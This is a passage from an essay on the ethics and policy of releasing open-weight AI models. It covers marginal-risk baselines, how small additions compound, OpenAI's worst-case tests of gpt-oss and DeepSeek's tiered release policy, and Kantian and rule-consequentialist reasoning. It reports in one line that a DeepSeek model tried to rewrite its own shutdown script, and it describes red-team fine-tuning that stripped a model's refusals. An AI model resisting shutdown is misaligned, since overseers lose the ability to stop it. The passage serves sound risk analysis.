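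The rule is also easier to apply than the calculations that Kagan's argument requires. The developer can run its own model and the best public one on the same tests and compare the scores, without having to guess what fourteen rivals will do.

However, the argument works only if the older model is a real substitute. It must be about as cheap, easy to use and reliable for the criminal, and it must remain available. Published weights do remain available, but a closed model may not.

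The argument also assumes that a model adds no risk if it is no more capable than those already available, which is false when harm depends on the number of models. In the example of the forged reviews, the ninth model may write no better than the eight already in circulation, so a side-by-side test will show no difference, yet its release overloads the website's staff. Developers tend to use marginal capability as a proxy for marginal risk because it is much easier to measure, but the proxy fails in the central case, where a model adds a large risk without adding any capability.

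### How the baseline changes the verdict

In an invented example, 100 amateurs each try to break into a small company's network. With search engines and ready-made hacking tools, 5 succeed. The best open-weight model raises this to 22. The best closed model would raise it to 45 if it answered every request, but only 15 succeed because it refuses many requests and its owner bans suspicious accounts. A developer has a new model that would let 30 succeed if it were fine-tuned for misuse. The developer has decided to publish the model only if it adds no more than 10 successes.

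| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools without AI | 5 | +25 | Withhold |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 15 | +15 | Withhold |
| Best open-weight model | 22 | +8 | Publish |
| Best closed model, without its safeguards | 45 | −15 | Publish |

The third row shows what this release would change today, because attackers will use the best option they have, which is the open model. The first row shows how much open-weight models have added to the danger altogether, which a government might want to know. No single developer's decision determines that total, but victims experience all of it.

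The baseline in the last row, the best closed models, is the least reliable. These models are usually more capable than the best open ones, so a developer who compares only raw ability can justify almost any release. On this baseline, even Kimi K3.1 Pro would add nothing, although it gave the public an ability that people could previously use only under a company's supervision. The comparison is fair only if the closed models' safeguards make no difference to attackers.

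### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a programming environment and trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They wanted to imitate an attacker with strong technical skills and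 a large budget.

OpenAI then tested whether the altered model reached "High" capability, the level at which the company's safety framework requires strong safeguards. It didn't, and it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below that level. OpenAI also examined whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The researchers compared the altered model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all unaltered, and at least one of these came close to it on most of the biology tests. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly, but not much, to the biological capability of open models. OpenAI has said that these results contributed to its decision to publish.

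The second comparison tended to overstate what gpt-oss added, since an attacker could also have fine-tuned the three rival models and narrowed the gap further. It therefore supports the claim that the addition was small. Because gpt-oss did not reach High capability, OpenAI never had to choose between the two tests, and the case doesn't show how it would have treated a model that reached High capability but only matched models already in circulation. The compounding objection, discussed below, concerns small additions like this one.

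### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek has made the comparison a general rule. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) covers in detail. The document's status is unclear because it had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 based on copies other people had saved.

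DeepSeek offers its models as a service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. The policy requires separate approval for each, because the weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers and a model that is fit for the service may still be unfit for publication. Staff must therefore test every candidate for open release with the filters off. Shortly before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them.

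The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so that a dangerous ability in one isn't missed because the model ranks as mediocre overall. Each rating depends on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models, which are mostly closed.

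| Tier | The model's rating in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, safety measures, tests without filters and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek must document, and the committee's approval |

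A *red line* is a level of danger that the company has decided not to cross, whatever anyone else has published. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five kinds of red line across the four areas depend on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages and should favour safety measures that still work after publication, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx. In every tier, DeepSeek does not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

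In the invented example, comparison with a powerful closed model made a release look harmless. The comparison has the opposite effect at DeepSeek, where the strictest condition applies once the company catches up with the closed leaders.

People inside the company decide how strict that condition is. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The policy also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who release them. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders couldn't tell how large a margin is.

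By 刘's account, DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to. The distinction is useful for a service on the company's own servers, but much less useful for published weights, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can change its inclinations.

A more basic difficulty is that both reference points move, so a model's level can fall while its capability stays the same. Suppose that in one risk area the strongest open-weight model scores 100 and the frontier is at 130. A DeepSeek model that scores 135 is L3. A few months later the closed companies reach 160, and the same model is now L2. Then another developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 140, and DeepSeek's model drops to L1, where the reported rules require no red-line analysis.

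Someone who accepts the case for ignoring existing risks will find this sensible, since withholding a model that scores 135 achieves little once one scoring 140 is public. But it lets the least cautious developer loosen the conditions for all the others, and it sets no limit on the number of L1 releases, even if the tenth comparable model is the one that does the damage. DeepSeek has noticed the issue, and 程 reports that its risk estimates must record a release's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, but the three tiers depend on capability alone.

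### When a competitor goes first

Several companies have written the same idea into the frameworks that govern their closed models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

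Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its safeguards, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk. It committed in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

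Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, included this comparison in its definition of the highest risk level, which applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies have equally dangerous models and one publishes its model, the other's no longer uniquely enables that scenario.

These clauses differ in how far they would let standards fall. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, four companies are at 9, and a fifth releases a dangerous model at 3. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the four could drop towards 3 but not reach it, so they could never set a new low for others to follow. If they were free to relax because their own addition to the risk was small, one of them might drop to 2, and the next company could then cite that as the new standard. Even under OpenAI's rule, the four could still drop a long way unless the requirement that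 overall risk must not meaningfully increase stopped them, and each company would assess its own adjustment separately.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses comparison more cautiously. A company that signs its safety chapter can take on lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must bring no new kind of serious risk. The company must also know a good deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which is easier to show for its own models than for a rival's. A competitor's release of a dangerous model would therefore not be enough to justify lighter duties.

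### How small additions compound

The "boiling frog" warning in the *International AI Safety Reports* is also an objection to the marginal-risk test, because small increases compound like interest. Suppose the best public model scores 100 on some measure of how much it helps an attacker, and developers may publish a model that exceeds the best public one by up to 5%. The first developer publishes at 105, which becomes the new baseline, so the second may go to 110.25. After *k* releases, the level can reach 100 × 1.05^*k*.

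| Allowance per release | Level after 5 releases | After 10 | After 15 | Releases needed to double the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 110 | 116 | 70 |
| 5% | 128 | 163 | 208 | 15 |
| 10% | 161 | 259 | 418 | 8 |

When each release may raise the level by 5%, fifteen releases can more than double it, even if every developer follows the rule. If the level starts at 100 and serious harm begins at 150, the ninth release causes that harm by raising the level from about 148 to 155. Its developer would find only a 5% increase, as the other eight did. Under a stricter allowance, reaching 150 would take more releases, but it could still happen.

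The example assumes that the developers publish one after another and that each uses the whole allowance. If all fifteen published on the same day, each would compare its model with the same baseline of 100. The level would then rise only to 105, but there would be fifteen new models in circulation. A remedy for the rising level may not help with the growing number of models, and vice versa.

It also assumes that "5% more" means the same thing at every point on the scale, which isn't true of real benchmarks. A score of 60% can't double on a test with a maximum of 100%, and an increase of a few points may be trivial in one part of the range and decisive in another. The figure of fifteen is therefore an illustration and not a forecast. The objection itself requires only that each permitted step is an increase and that the next developer measures from the new level.

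Under a different rule, developers may publish only models weaker than the best public one. If that model is at 100, the first developer might publish at 98 and the second at 99, but the best public model stays at 100 however many follow. DeepSeek's L1 tier works this way in each risk area, provided that every other developer follows the same limit. If one of them ignores it and publishes at 150, the limit for everyone else rises to 150.

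The rule has other gaps. A slightly weaker model may still reach more people if it runs on a laptop. If a test can understate a model's ability by 5%, a model that seems just weaker than the best public one may be almost 5% stronger. A run of such mistakes would raise the level in the same way as an explicit allowance, so a developer should publish only if its model is weaker by more than the likely error. Most important for the central case, the rule doesn't limit the number of releases, so ten models between 90 and 99 could still overwhelm a defence that can handle nine.

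A strict version would also block harmless improvements, because if every developer obeyed it, no open-weight model could ever improve on the best existing one in the areas the rule covers.

### Fixed baselines, total limits and better defences

One reply is to keep the test but fix the baseline. If developers always measured from the original 100, a 5% allowance would limit both the first release and the fifteenth to 105. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a similar fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. To decide whether a model has High capability, the company asks how much the model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

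A fixed baseline ends the compounding, but the rule loses its best argument. Suppose a developer outside the scheme has already published a model at 150. A company with a model at 110 would still have to withhold it, even though criminals could download a much stronger one. There will be more cases like this over time, and someone will propose updating the baseline. If the companies agree to update it whenever it looks out of date, they will again have a moving baseline, with larger and less frequent steps.

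A second reply is to limit the total. Each developer would consider how high the total would be after its release, as well as how much the release would add. With a limit of 150, the first eight developers in the example could publish and the ninth could not. DeepSeek's red lines are limits of this sort for L2 and L3 models. Unlike a comparison with the single best public model, such a limit can count models as well as capability. But somebody has to know roughly where serious harm begins, and developers adopted marginal risk partly because they didn't know this.

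The third reply is that defences improve as well, so doubling the power of attackers' tools need not double the harm. That is true if defences improve fast enough. Suppose the danger is the level of attack divided by the level of defence, and defences improve by 1% a month. If a release that raises the level of attack by 5% comes out every five months, defences improve by about 5.1% between releases and the danger falls slightly. If one comes out every month, the danger grows by about 4% a month and doubles in 18 months. Fifteen releases that would be harmless if spread over six years would therefore be close to disastrous if they all came out within fifteen months.

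Open models can speed up the defence as well, and DeepSeek cites this as one reason for publishing its own. But the gains are uneven. A software company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, while a hospital may run the unpatched version for years, and no software update protects anyone from a new biological virus. A developer that relies on improving defences therefore needs evidence about the particular harm its model could do and, although the marginal-risk test doesn't require it, about how soon the next releases will come.

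## Kant's test and conditional maxims

Act consequentialism and the marginal-risk test both judge a release by what it alone adds. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a different test, the *Formula of Universal Law*, which says that people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to become a universal law. A developer would have to ask whether it could want every developer in its position to act on the same maxim.

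*Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland 2024) illustrates the appeal of such a test with a thousand fishers who agree to clean a polluted lake. One of them reasons that if enough of the others do their part, the lake will recover without him, and if too few do, the fish will die whatever he does, so he may as well stay at home. If one person's work makes no difference, an act consequentialist can't fault his decision, but all thousand fishers can reason the same way, and if they do, they will lose their living. The fifteen developers can use the same excuse. Kantians object that anyone who reasons this way relies on others to do what he won't do himself.

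### Maxims that cannot be conceived and maxims that cannot be willed

One of the two ways a maxim can fail Kant's test is that it can't even be conceived as a universal law. Kant's example is borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow by making them. Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, explains the failure as a practical contradiction, in which a means stops working once everyone with the same purpose uses it.

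Other maxims could be universal laws, but nobody could rationally want them to be. We can imagine a world in which no one ever helps a stranger, but Kant thought that nobody could will it, because anyone may need help some day. He held that acting on a maxim we cannot conceive as a universal law breaks a strict duty, while acting on one we can conceive but not will as a universal law breaks a duty that leaves some freedom about when and how to fulfil it.

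The developers' maxim in the central case was "To attract users, I will publish my model once it passes my own safety tests." All fifteen can act on it, and each will still attract some users, though fewer than if it published alone. The maxim is therefore conceivable as a universal law. To see whether anyone could will it as one, suppose again that each release does 20 units of good and that the tenth triggers a harm of 1,000. If all fifteen publish, the total is 15 × 20 − 1,000 = −700, compared with 0 if none does. The developers would have to live with this harm, so they couldn't rationally will that everyone act on the maxim.

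The two failures are harder to tell apart if purposes can be implicit, as Wieland assumes. The fisher may say that he only wants a free weekend, but he also wants fish to catch. A developer that wants users presumably also wants customers who trust AI and a government that still allows open models. If the harm destroyed that trust and permission, universal publication would defeat the developer's own purposes, which is a practical contradiction.

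A developer might pass Kant's test because the harm would fall only on other people. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, imagines a white hotel owner under segregation who is content for every owner to exclude black guests, because he will never be excluded himself. Similarly, a developer could will that all fifteen developers publish their models if criminals used them only to defraud people in countries where it did no business. In *Responses*, Parfit would ask what everyone could rationally will, including the victims. The maxim then fails even for a developer that the harm would never reach.

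### The threshold objection

Parfit thinks Kant's test works best when each act has roughly the same effect however many people do it. Each boat that overfishes may impose only a trivial burden on anyone else, so an act utilitarian could miss what is wrong with overfishing, but nobody could will that everyone overfish.

Kant's test works less well in threshold cases. Parfit raised this *threshold objection* in a draft of his book *On What Matters*, which *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012) summarises. Suppose someone has no children in order to devote their life to philosophy, as Kant did. Nobody suffers if a few people do this, and philosophy may gain, but humanity would die out if everyone did. Nobody could will that, so Kant's way of life fails his test.

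The third developer's release does 20 units of good and no harm, but it acts on a maxim that nobody could will all fifteen developers to follow, so by Kant's test its release is as wrong as the tenth. The verdict also depends on how many developers there are. If only nine companies could train such a model, all nine could publish, for a total of 180 units of good, and the maxim would pass. If a tenth company then gained the ability, the maxim would fail for all ten, even if the tenth didn't intend to publish.

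Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who has defended Kant's test, has two replies. The first is that we should imagine a world in which everyone feels morally free to forgo children but only those who want to forgo them do, rather than one in which everyone does. Most people want children, so humanity survives. Wieland quotes Pogge's example of a scholar who does no physical work, which is unobjectionable if enough other people enjoy physical work. But if most of them would rather be scholars, and produce food only out of duty or under compulsion, the scholar is living off their sacrifice.

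For AI, this reply means that the result of the test depends on why the other developers hold back. Suppose six of the fifteen make their money by selling access to closed models and wouldn't publish even if they thought it acceptable. If everyone felt free to publish, nine would, and the maxim would pass. But suppose the six would like to publish and refrain only because of the danger. Then all fifteen would publish if they felt free to, and the maxim would fail. The nine that do publish would be relying on the reluctant restraint of the other six, as the scholar relies on reluctant farmers for food.

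Parfit was not convinced, because the reply seems to require willing that people believe something false. For example, the belief that every developer may publish is false if the tenth release would be a disaster. Wieland adds that it is hard to know what people would do if no one had moral scruples about the act.

Pogge also replies that ordinary maxims contain unstated conditions. Someone who decides to become a dentist means to do so only if there is enough work for another dentist, so we needn't imagine a world in which everyone is a dentist. People who forgo children for philosophy presumably take for granted that others will have children.

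Parfit answered that someone could hold such a maxim unconditionally. A fanatic might insist on being a dentist even if everyone else became one. Wieland quotes a passage in which Parfit imagines maxims that would turn us all into "childless underemployed Icelandic dentists". These maxims fail Kant's test, but Parfit thinks it is a mistake to condemn such fanatics while they are few, because their acts do no harm. The developer of the third model may also be a fanatic who would have been just as willing to publish the thirteenth.

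To deal with fanatics, Parfit proposed considering the act in its circumstances. On his proposal, people act wrongly unless they could rationally will that everyone in similar circumstances do the same thing if they can. When only two comparable models are public, anyone could will that a developer in that situation publish a third.

### Four maxims for developers

Once maxims may contain conditions, a developer has several to choose from:

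1. The *safe-alone maxim*: publish whenever my own model is safe alone.
2. The *limit maxim*: publish if fewer than nine comparable models are public.
3. The *weaker-model maxim*: publish only models weaker than the best public one.
4. The *retaliation maxim*: hold back unless a rival publishes, and then publish anything.

The safe-alone maxim fails because everyone acting on it leads to the earlier total of −700. If everyone acts on the limit maxim, nine developers publish in turn and the other six hold back. The total is then 180 with no harm, the same result that act consequentialists reach when they know the count and the threshold. Anyone could therefore will the limit maxim as a universal law.

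The conditional maxim passes Kant's test only if its details are right. If all fifteen developers decide on the same morning, each sees that no one else has released a model and releases its own, and the total is −700 again. The maxim therefore has to count releases that are about to happen. Its limit also has to be below the real threshold. The word "comparable" leaves a loophole, since a developer whose model is slightly better than the rest could decide that no other model is comparable and start counting from zero. The maxim also doesn't settle which nine developers should get to release.

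If every developer had always acted on the weaker-model maxim, there would be no open-weight models, because the first could not have been weaker than an existing open model. Parfit mentions similar everyday maxims, such as never taking the first slice of a cake. If everyone acts on that maxim, nobody eats any cake, but this doesn't make it wrong to wait. It would be just as strange to call a developer's caution immoral because it relies on another developer releasing a model first.

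Every developer can act on the weaker-model maxim in a world that already has open models. The maxim limits the models' capability but not their number, so it passes Kant's test if harm depends only on capability and may fail if harm depends on how many models are public.

If all fifteen developers act on the retaliation maxim, nobody publishes first, so the condition for publishing is never met and the total is 0. The world loses the good that open models could have done but suffers no harm. A developer could rationally will this outcome, certainly in preference to −700. The maxim therefore passes Kant's test, even though it includes a resolution to publish any model, however dangerous.

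Parfit's parallel is a rule of avoiding violence until someone else uses it, then retaliating without restriction. *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* finds it unclear why he thought such a rule would pass Kant's test. The likely reason is that in the world Kant asks us to imagine, where everyone follows the rule, nobody is violent first, so the unrestricted retaliation never happens. The competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks have a milder version of this structure.

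### Everyone, some people or no one

Parfit revised the formula again to exclude such rules. He proposed that it is wrong to act on a maxim unless one could rationally will both that everyone act on it and that any other number of people do, rather than no one. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski counts Parfit among several philosophers who have turned to worlds where only some people comply, because some rules work well only if everybody follows them.

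To apply the revision, we have to specify what people do if they don't act on the maxim. Suppose these developers publish any model that is safe on its own. If nobody acts on the maxim, all fifteen publish and the total is −700.

| Maxim | All fifteen act on it | Fourteen act on it and one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-alone | −700 | −700 |
| Limit of nine models | 180 | 180 or −800 |
| Limit of eight models | 160 | 160 or 180 |
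| Retaliation | 0 | −700 or worse |

Under the retaliation maxim, one outsider is enough to free the other fourteen from all restraint. If three of those fourteen have models that would each do 1,000 units of harm alone, the total is 300 − 1,000 − 3,000 = −3,700. Nobody could will that over −700, so the maxim fails.

With a limit of nine, the result depends on when the outsider publishes. If it publishes early, the others count its model and stop when the total reaches nine. If it waits until nine models are out, it publishes the tenth, and the world suffers the full harm but gets the benefits of only ten releases, for a net of 200 − 1,000 = −800. This is slightly worse than if nobody had tried to keep to a limit.

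Lowering the limit to eight leaves room for one outsider to publish without causing the harm. The net benefit is 20 units lower if everyone complies, but 980 units higher if an outsider publishes at the end. The limit must fall by one more for each additional outsider, and if ten developers are determined to publish, no limit will prevent the harm.

Even a limit with spare places fails a strict reading of Parfit's revision. Suppose fourteen developers ignore the limit and the only one that respects it comes last. The harm has already happened, so that developer gives up 20 units of good without preventing any harm, and the total is −720 instead of −700. It seems excessive to reject the maxim for this, when it could improve the result by hundreds of units if enough others followed it. The weaker-model maxim avoids the problem if only capability matters and the public models are already past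 the danger point, since a weaker model can still do some good without raising the level of capability available to the public.

Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, disputes Parfit's demand that a maxim do well however many people act on it. Ridge accepts Parfit's insight that every level of acceptance matters but argues that Parfit's way of using it faces a fatal objection.

### Relevant conditions and tailored ones

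If adding conditions can make a maxim pass Kant's test, a dishonest developer could add whatever conditions it needs. Parfit imagines a thief who steals from a woman dressed in white while she eats strawberries and reads the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief's maxim is to steal in exactly these circumstances, which will probably never recur, so the thief can will that everyone act on the maxim. Parfit calls this the *rarity objection*. A developer could likewise resolve to publish any model that has exactly 412 billion weights and is finished on a Tuesday in November, conditions that few other developers are likely to meet.

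Parfit answers that the dress and the strawberries are irrelevant. A relevant description might be that the thief steals from someone no richer, purely for amusement, and nobody could will that everyone do that. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a blog post about the case, objects that this assumes part of what Kant's test was supposed to supply. If we have to know which features of an act matter morally before we can apply the test, we are relying on some more fundamental theory. A commenter thought that Kantians could reasonably treat relevance as a basic idea.

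Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, suggest that the relevant properties are those that affect whether we have reason to want something to happen. For example, when someone could receive a benefit, it matters how badly off that person is and whether others need the benefit more, but not the person's sex or skin colour. We can apply this test with a view about what is better or worse, without first deciding which acts are wrong, so it avoids the most obvious circularity.

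By this standard, the number of comparable public models is a relevant condition, unlike the day of the week, because the tenth release has an effect that the third doesn't. A condition such as "if mine is the first open model from my country" is relevant if the model works in a language that existing models handle badly, but not if it merely distinguishes the developer from fourteen others with equivalent models.

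A condition may also be relevant to one act and not to another. After a rival publishes a model, releasing a similar one may well add less harm than it would have before. That is a reason to reconsider whether to publish a similar model, but not a far more dangerous one. Under the retaliation maxim, the rival's release counts as a reason to publish either model.

Another proposal is to include a detail in the maxim only if changing it would change what the person did. This would exclude the Tuesday in November if the developer would have published on a Wednesday too. But Wieland argues that this allows too many details. A slaveholder might well stop if others would enslave him in return, so he could sincerely adopt the maxim of keeping a slave when others do not enslave him. Everyone could act on that maxim without defeating its purpose, yet it is obviously wrong. A developer may be just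 as sincere in saying that it will publish only when enough others hold back.

### Judging the policy and judging the release

Parfit also objected to judging acts by general policies. In his *mixed maxims objection*, an egoist follows the maxim of doing whatever is best for himself. He sometimes cheats people, but he also pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Nobody could will that everyone be an egoist, so by Kant's formula he acts wrongly even when he saves the child. Parfit argues that we may sometimes act on a maxim even if we shouldn't always act on it.

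Parfit came to see the fanatics in the threshold objection as an instance of the problem of mixed maxims. The safe-alone maxim is mixed because it leads to both harmless and harmful releases. *The mixed maxims objection to Kant*, a short note on Parfit's argument, points out that someone with a mixed maxim might never do wrong, simply because the occasion never arises. A developer that always happened to publish early could be lucky in this way.

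Parfit concluded that Kant's formula should apply to what people intentionally do and not to their policies. Hoesch and Sticker want to assess both. In their view, an act is permissible if the person could have done it on at least one acceptable maxim, meaning one that mentions only morally relevant properties and that we could will as a universal law. The policy the person actually acts on may still be at fault. For example, an egoist who takes medicine for a cold harms nobody, but his policy is at fault because he would have taken the medicine even if someone else had needed it to survive.

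Suppose two developers publish the second and third models. One publishes only if fewer than nine comparable models are already public, and the other would publish regardless of the number. Both releases are permissible, since either developer could have acted on the maxim that includes the limit. But the policy of the one without a limit is defective, because that developer would also have published a tenth model. The releases themselves don't reveal this difference, so someone would have to ask each developer what it would do if nine comparable models were already public.

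Hoesch and Sticker's proposal is less helpful when all fifteen publish at once. Each developer could cite this maxim: "I will publish if, and only if, enough others are publishing to cause the harm anyway." The condition appears relevant because it separates a release that triggers the harm from one that only adds 20 units of good. But if everyone acts on the maxim, the result could be that nobody publishes or that everybody does. Developers could will the maxim with the harmless outcome in mind and then use it to defend the harmful one, with the excuse that others would have caused the harm anyway.

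### What others do and what they want

Wieland proposes making maxims conditional on other people's preferences instead of their conduct. Someone who plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid waiting for a court depends on others not doing the same, just as the fisher who stays at home does. Yet only the fisher seems to do anything wrong. According to Wieland, this is because the tennis player would choose another time if too many others wanted to play then, whereas the fisher stays at home whether or not the others want to do the same.

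Kant's test blocks the excuse that everyone else is publishing. The other fourteen developers also want the users that a release would bring and would also rather avoid the disadvantages of holding back. A developer that publishes anyway acts on a maxim that would bring about the harm if everyone followed it. If it cares about avoiding that harm, it is making an exception for itself. On this view, all fifteen act wrongly, even though none of them could have changed the outcome alone.

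Wieland's view also differs from Pogge's, which allows a developer to publish if enough others don't want to. Wieland imagines a shared flat in which two people clean because they enjoy the exercise, while the third does nothing. He is blameless if he would help once the others stopped enjoying it. If he doesn't care what they want, he acts unfairly even though they are happy to do the work. A developer could likewise be at fault for ignoring its rivals' reasons for keeping their models closed, even if those reasons turned out to be purely commercial.

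The approach is harder to apply when more developers want to publish than can safely do so. Suppose twelve want to publish and there is room for nine. If each holds back because too many others want to publish, nobody does, and the world loses 180 units of good. Wieland notices a similar problem in philosophy, where more people want jobs than there are posts, and treats it as a competition. Candidates may try as hard as they can to get a job, whatever the others prefer, because everyone can act on that maxim. But a candidate who fails harms nobody, whereas a developer racing for the ninth place may accidentally publish a tenth model and exceed the safe number.

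## Rules that not every developer will follow

Parfit revised Kant's test because not everyone will act on a given maxim. Rule consequentialists face the same difficulty. They hold that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. On this view, a developer should ask which rule about publishing would do the most good if developers in general adopted it, and follow it. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* sets out one argument for this approach. If the goal of morality is to produce good consequences, the best moral theory for people to accept is presumably the one that produces the best consequences when they accept it.

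### Harms that no single act causes

Perl (2021), in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, uses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson to show what rule consequentialism adds. A sheriff has no idea who committed a murder, and a mob will hang five people unless he frames one innocent person. If he can keep the secret, framing that person saves a net four lives, and an act consequentialist may have to approve. But people are much better off when they trust their courts, and no single sheriff can create or destroy that trust. Rule consequentialists can account for it because they compare what sheriffs in general do.

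Suppose twenty developers can each release a model. Each release does 20 units of good, but the tenth also causes 1,000 units of harm. If all twenty release, the total is 400 − 1,000 = −600. An act consequentialist can't object to any one of these releases, because a developer that held back alone would lower the total to −620. A rule consequentialist can object, because the total would be 0 if all twenty followed the rule "never release".

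Some rule consequentialists compare what would happen if people complied with each rule. Others compare what would happen if people accepted it, which includes being disposed to follow it and feeling guilty about breaking it. Getting people to accept a rule takes effort, because someone has to teach it to each new generation, and complicated or demanding rules take more teaching.

### Does the view collapse into act consequentialism?

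According to an old objection to rule consequentialism, a rule seems better with an exception for every case where following it has worse results than breaking it. With all these exceptions, the best rules would just require whatever act consequentialism recommends.

Podgorski thinks this argument fails, partly because, as Gibbard and Regan showed, people can each do their individual best and still produce a poor result together. The argument also shows only that the two theories agree when everyone follows the best rule. Suppose the first release, not the tenth, does all 1,000 units of harm. While all twenty developers obey "never release", an act consequentialist agrees with the rule, because breaking it would do far more harm than good. But once two developers have released their models, the harm is done, and an act consequentialist would tell the other eighteen to release theirs too,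 for 360 more units of good, even though the rule still forbids it.

Versions based on acceptance have a further defence, since a rule with endless exceptions is hard to teach. That matters less for twenty companies with written policies than for humanity as a whole. Richard Brandt, an earlier rule consequentialist, raised a more relevant worry. According to Smith's *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Brandt rejected rules that excuse people once enough others are contributing, because people too easily believe that enough others are. Smith replies that it is sometimes perfectly clear whether enough others are contributing. A developer can count its rivals' releases, but it may still be too ready to believe that the total is far below the level at which harm occurs.

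### The ideal world objection

The theories give different answers when some people break the rules, which creates a problem for rule consequentialism that Parfit called the *ideal world objection*. His example is pacifism. The rule "never use violence" would have very good results if everyone followed it, but in a world with some violent people, it forbids using force to defend their victims.

Adding a condition to a rule doesn't help if the test assumes that everyone complies, because the condition is then never met, as with the retaliation maxim. Rules that permit self-defence, or even unlimited killing, once someone else is violent therefore score the same as plain pacifism. Hooker, whose version of the theory is the best known, would break such ties in favour of the rule closest to conventional morality, but there is little conventional morality about publishing model weights.

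If the first release does all the harm, "never release" is the best rule that the developers could all follow. But if eighteen comply and two publish, the total is 40 − 1,000 = −960. The eighteen prevent no harm by holding back, and the world loses the 360 units of good that their models would have done. If the harm instead begins at the tenth release, the same 90% compliance produces 40 units of good and no harm. Full compliance gives a total of 0 in both cases, so a test that considers only full compliance would miss the difference.

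### Four ways to allow for non-compliance

Hooker proposes assessing rules on the assumption that about 90% of people accept them. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe this figure as a compromise, high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone but low enough that the rules have to deal with people who reject them. Ridge objects that any single figure is arbitrary, and would average a rule's results across all rates of acceptance. Smith proposes judging each rule at the acceptance rate where it does best, since a generation choosing what to teach its children would also choose how insistently to teach it. Parfit's version requires a rule to do best at every rate.

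The table applies these tests to "never release", on the assumption that developers who accept the rule obey it and each of the others publishes one model. If nobody accepts the rule, the total is −600 in both columns, so a score above −600 means the rule does better than letting everyone publish.

| Test | Harm begins at the tenth release | First release does all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 |
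| Hooker: 90% | 40 | −960 |
| Smith: the rule's best rate | 180, at 55% | 0, at 100% |
| Ridge: average of all rates | −324 | −752 |
| Parfit: every rate | Below −600 from 5% to 50% | Below −600 from 5% to 95% |

Hooker's and Ridge's tests give sensible results here. Under both, "never release" beats free publication when restraint can prevent the harm and fails when a couple of defectors make restraint useless. Judging the rule at its best rate brings back the original problem in the right-hand column, because the best rate there is 100%. The rule fails Parfit's test even in the left-hand column, because when ten developers publish and ten hold back, the harm occurs anyway and the world loses the benefits of the ten withheld models.

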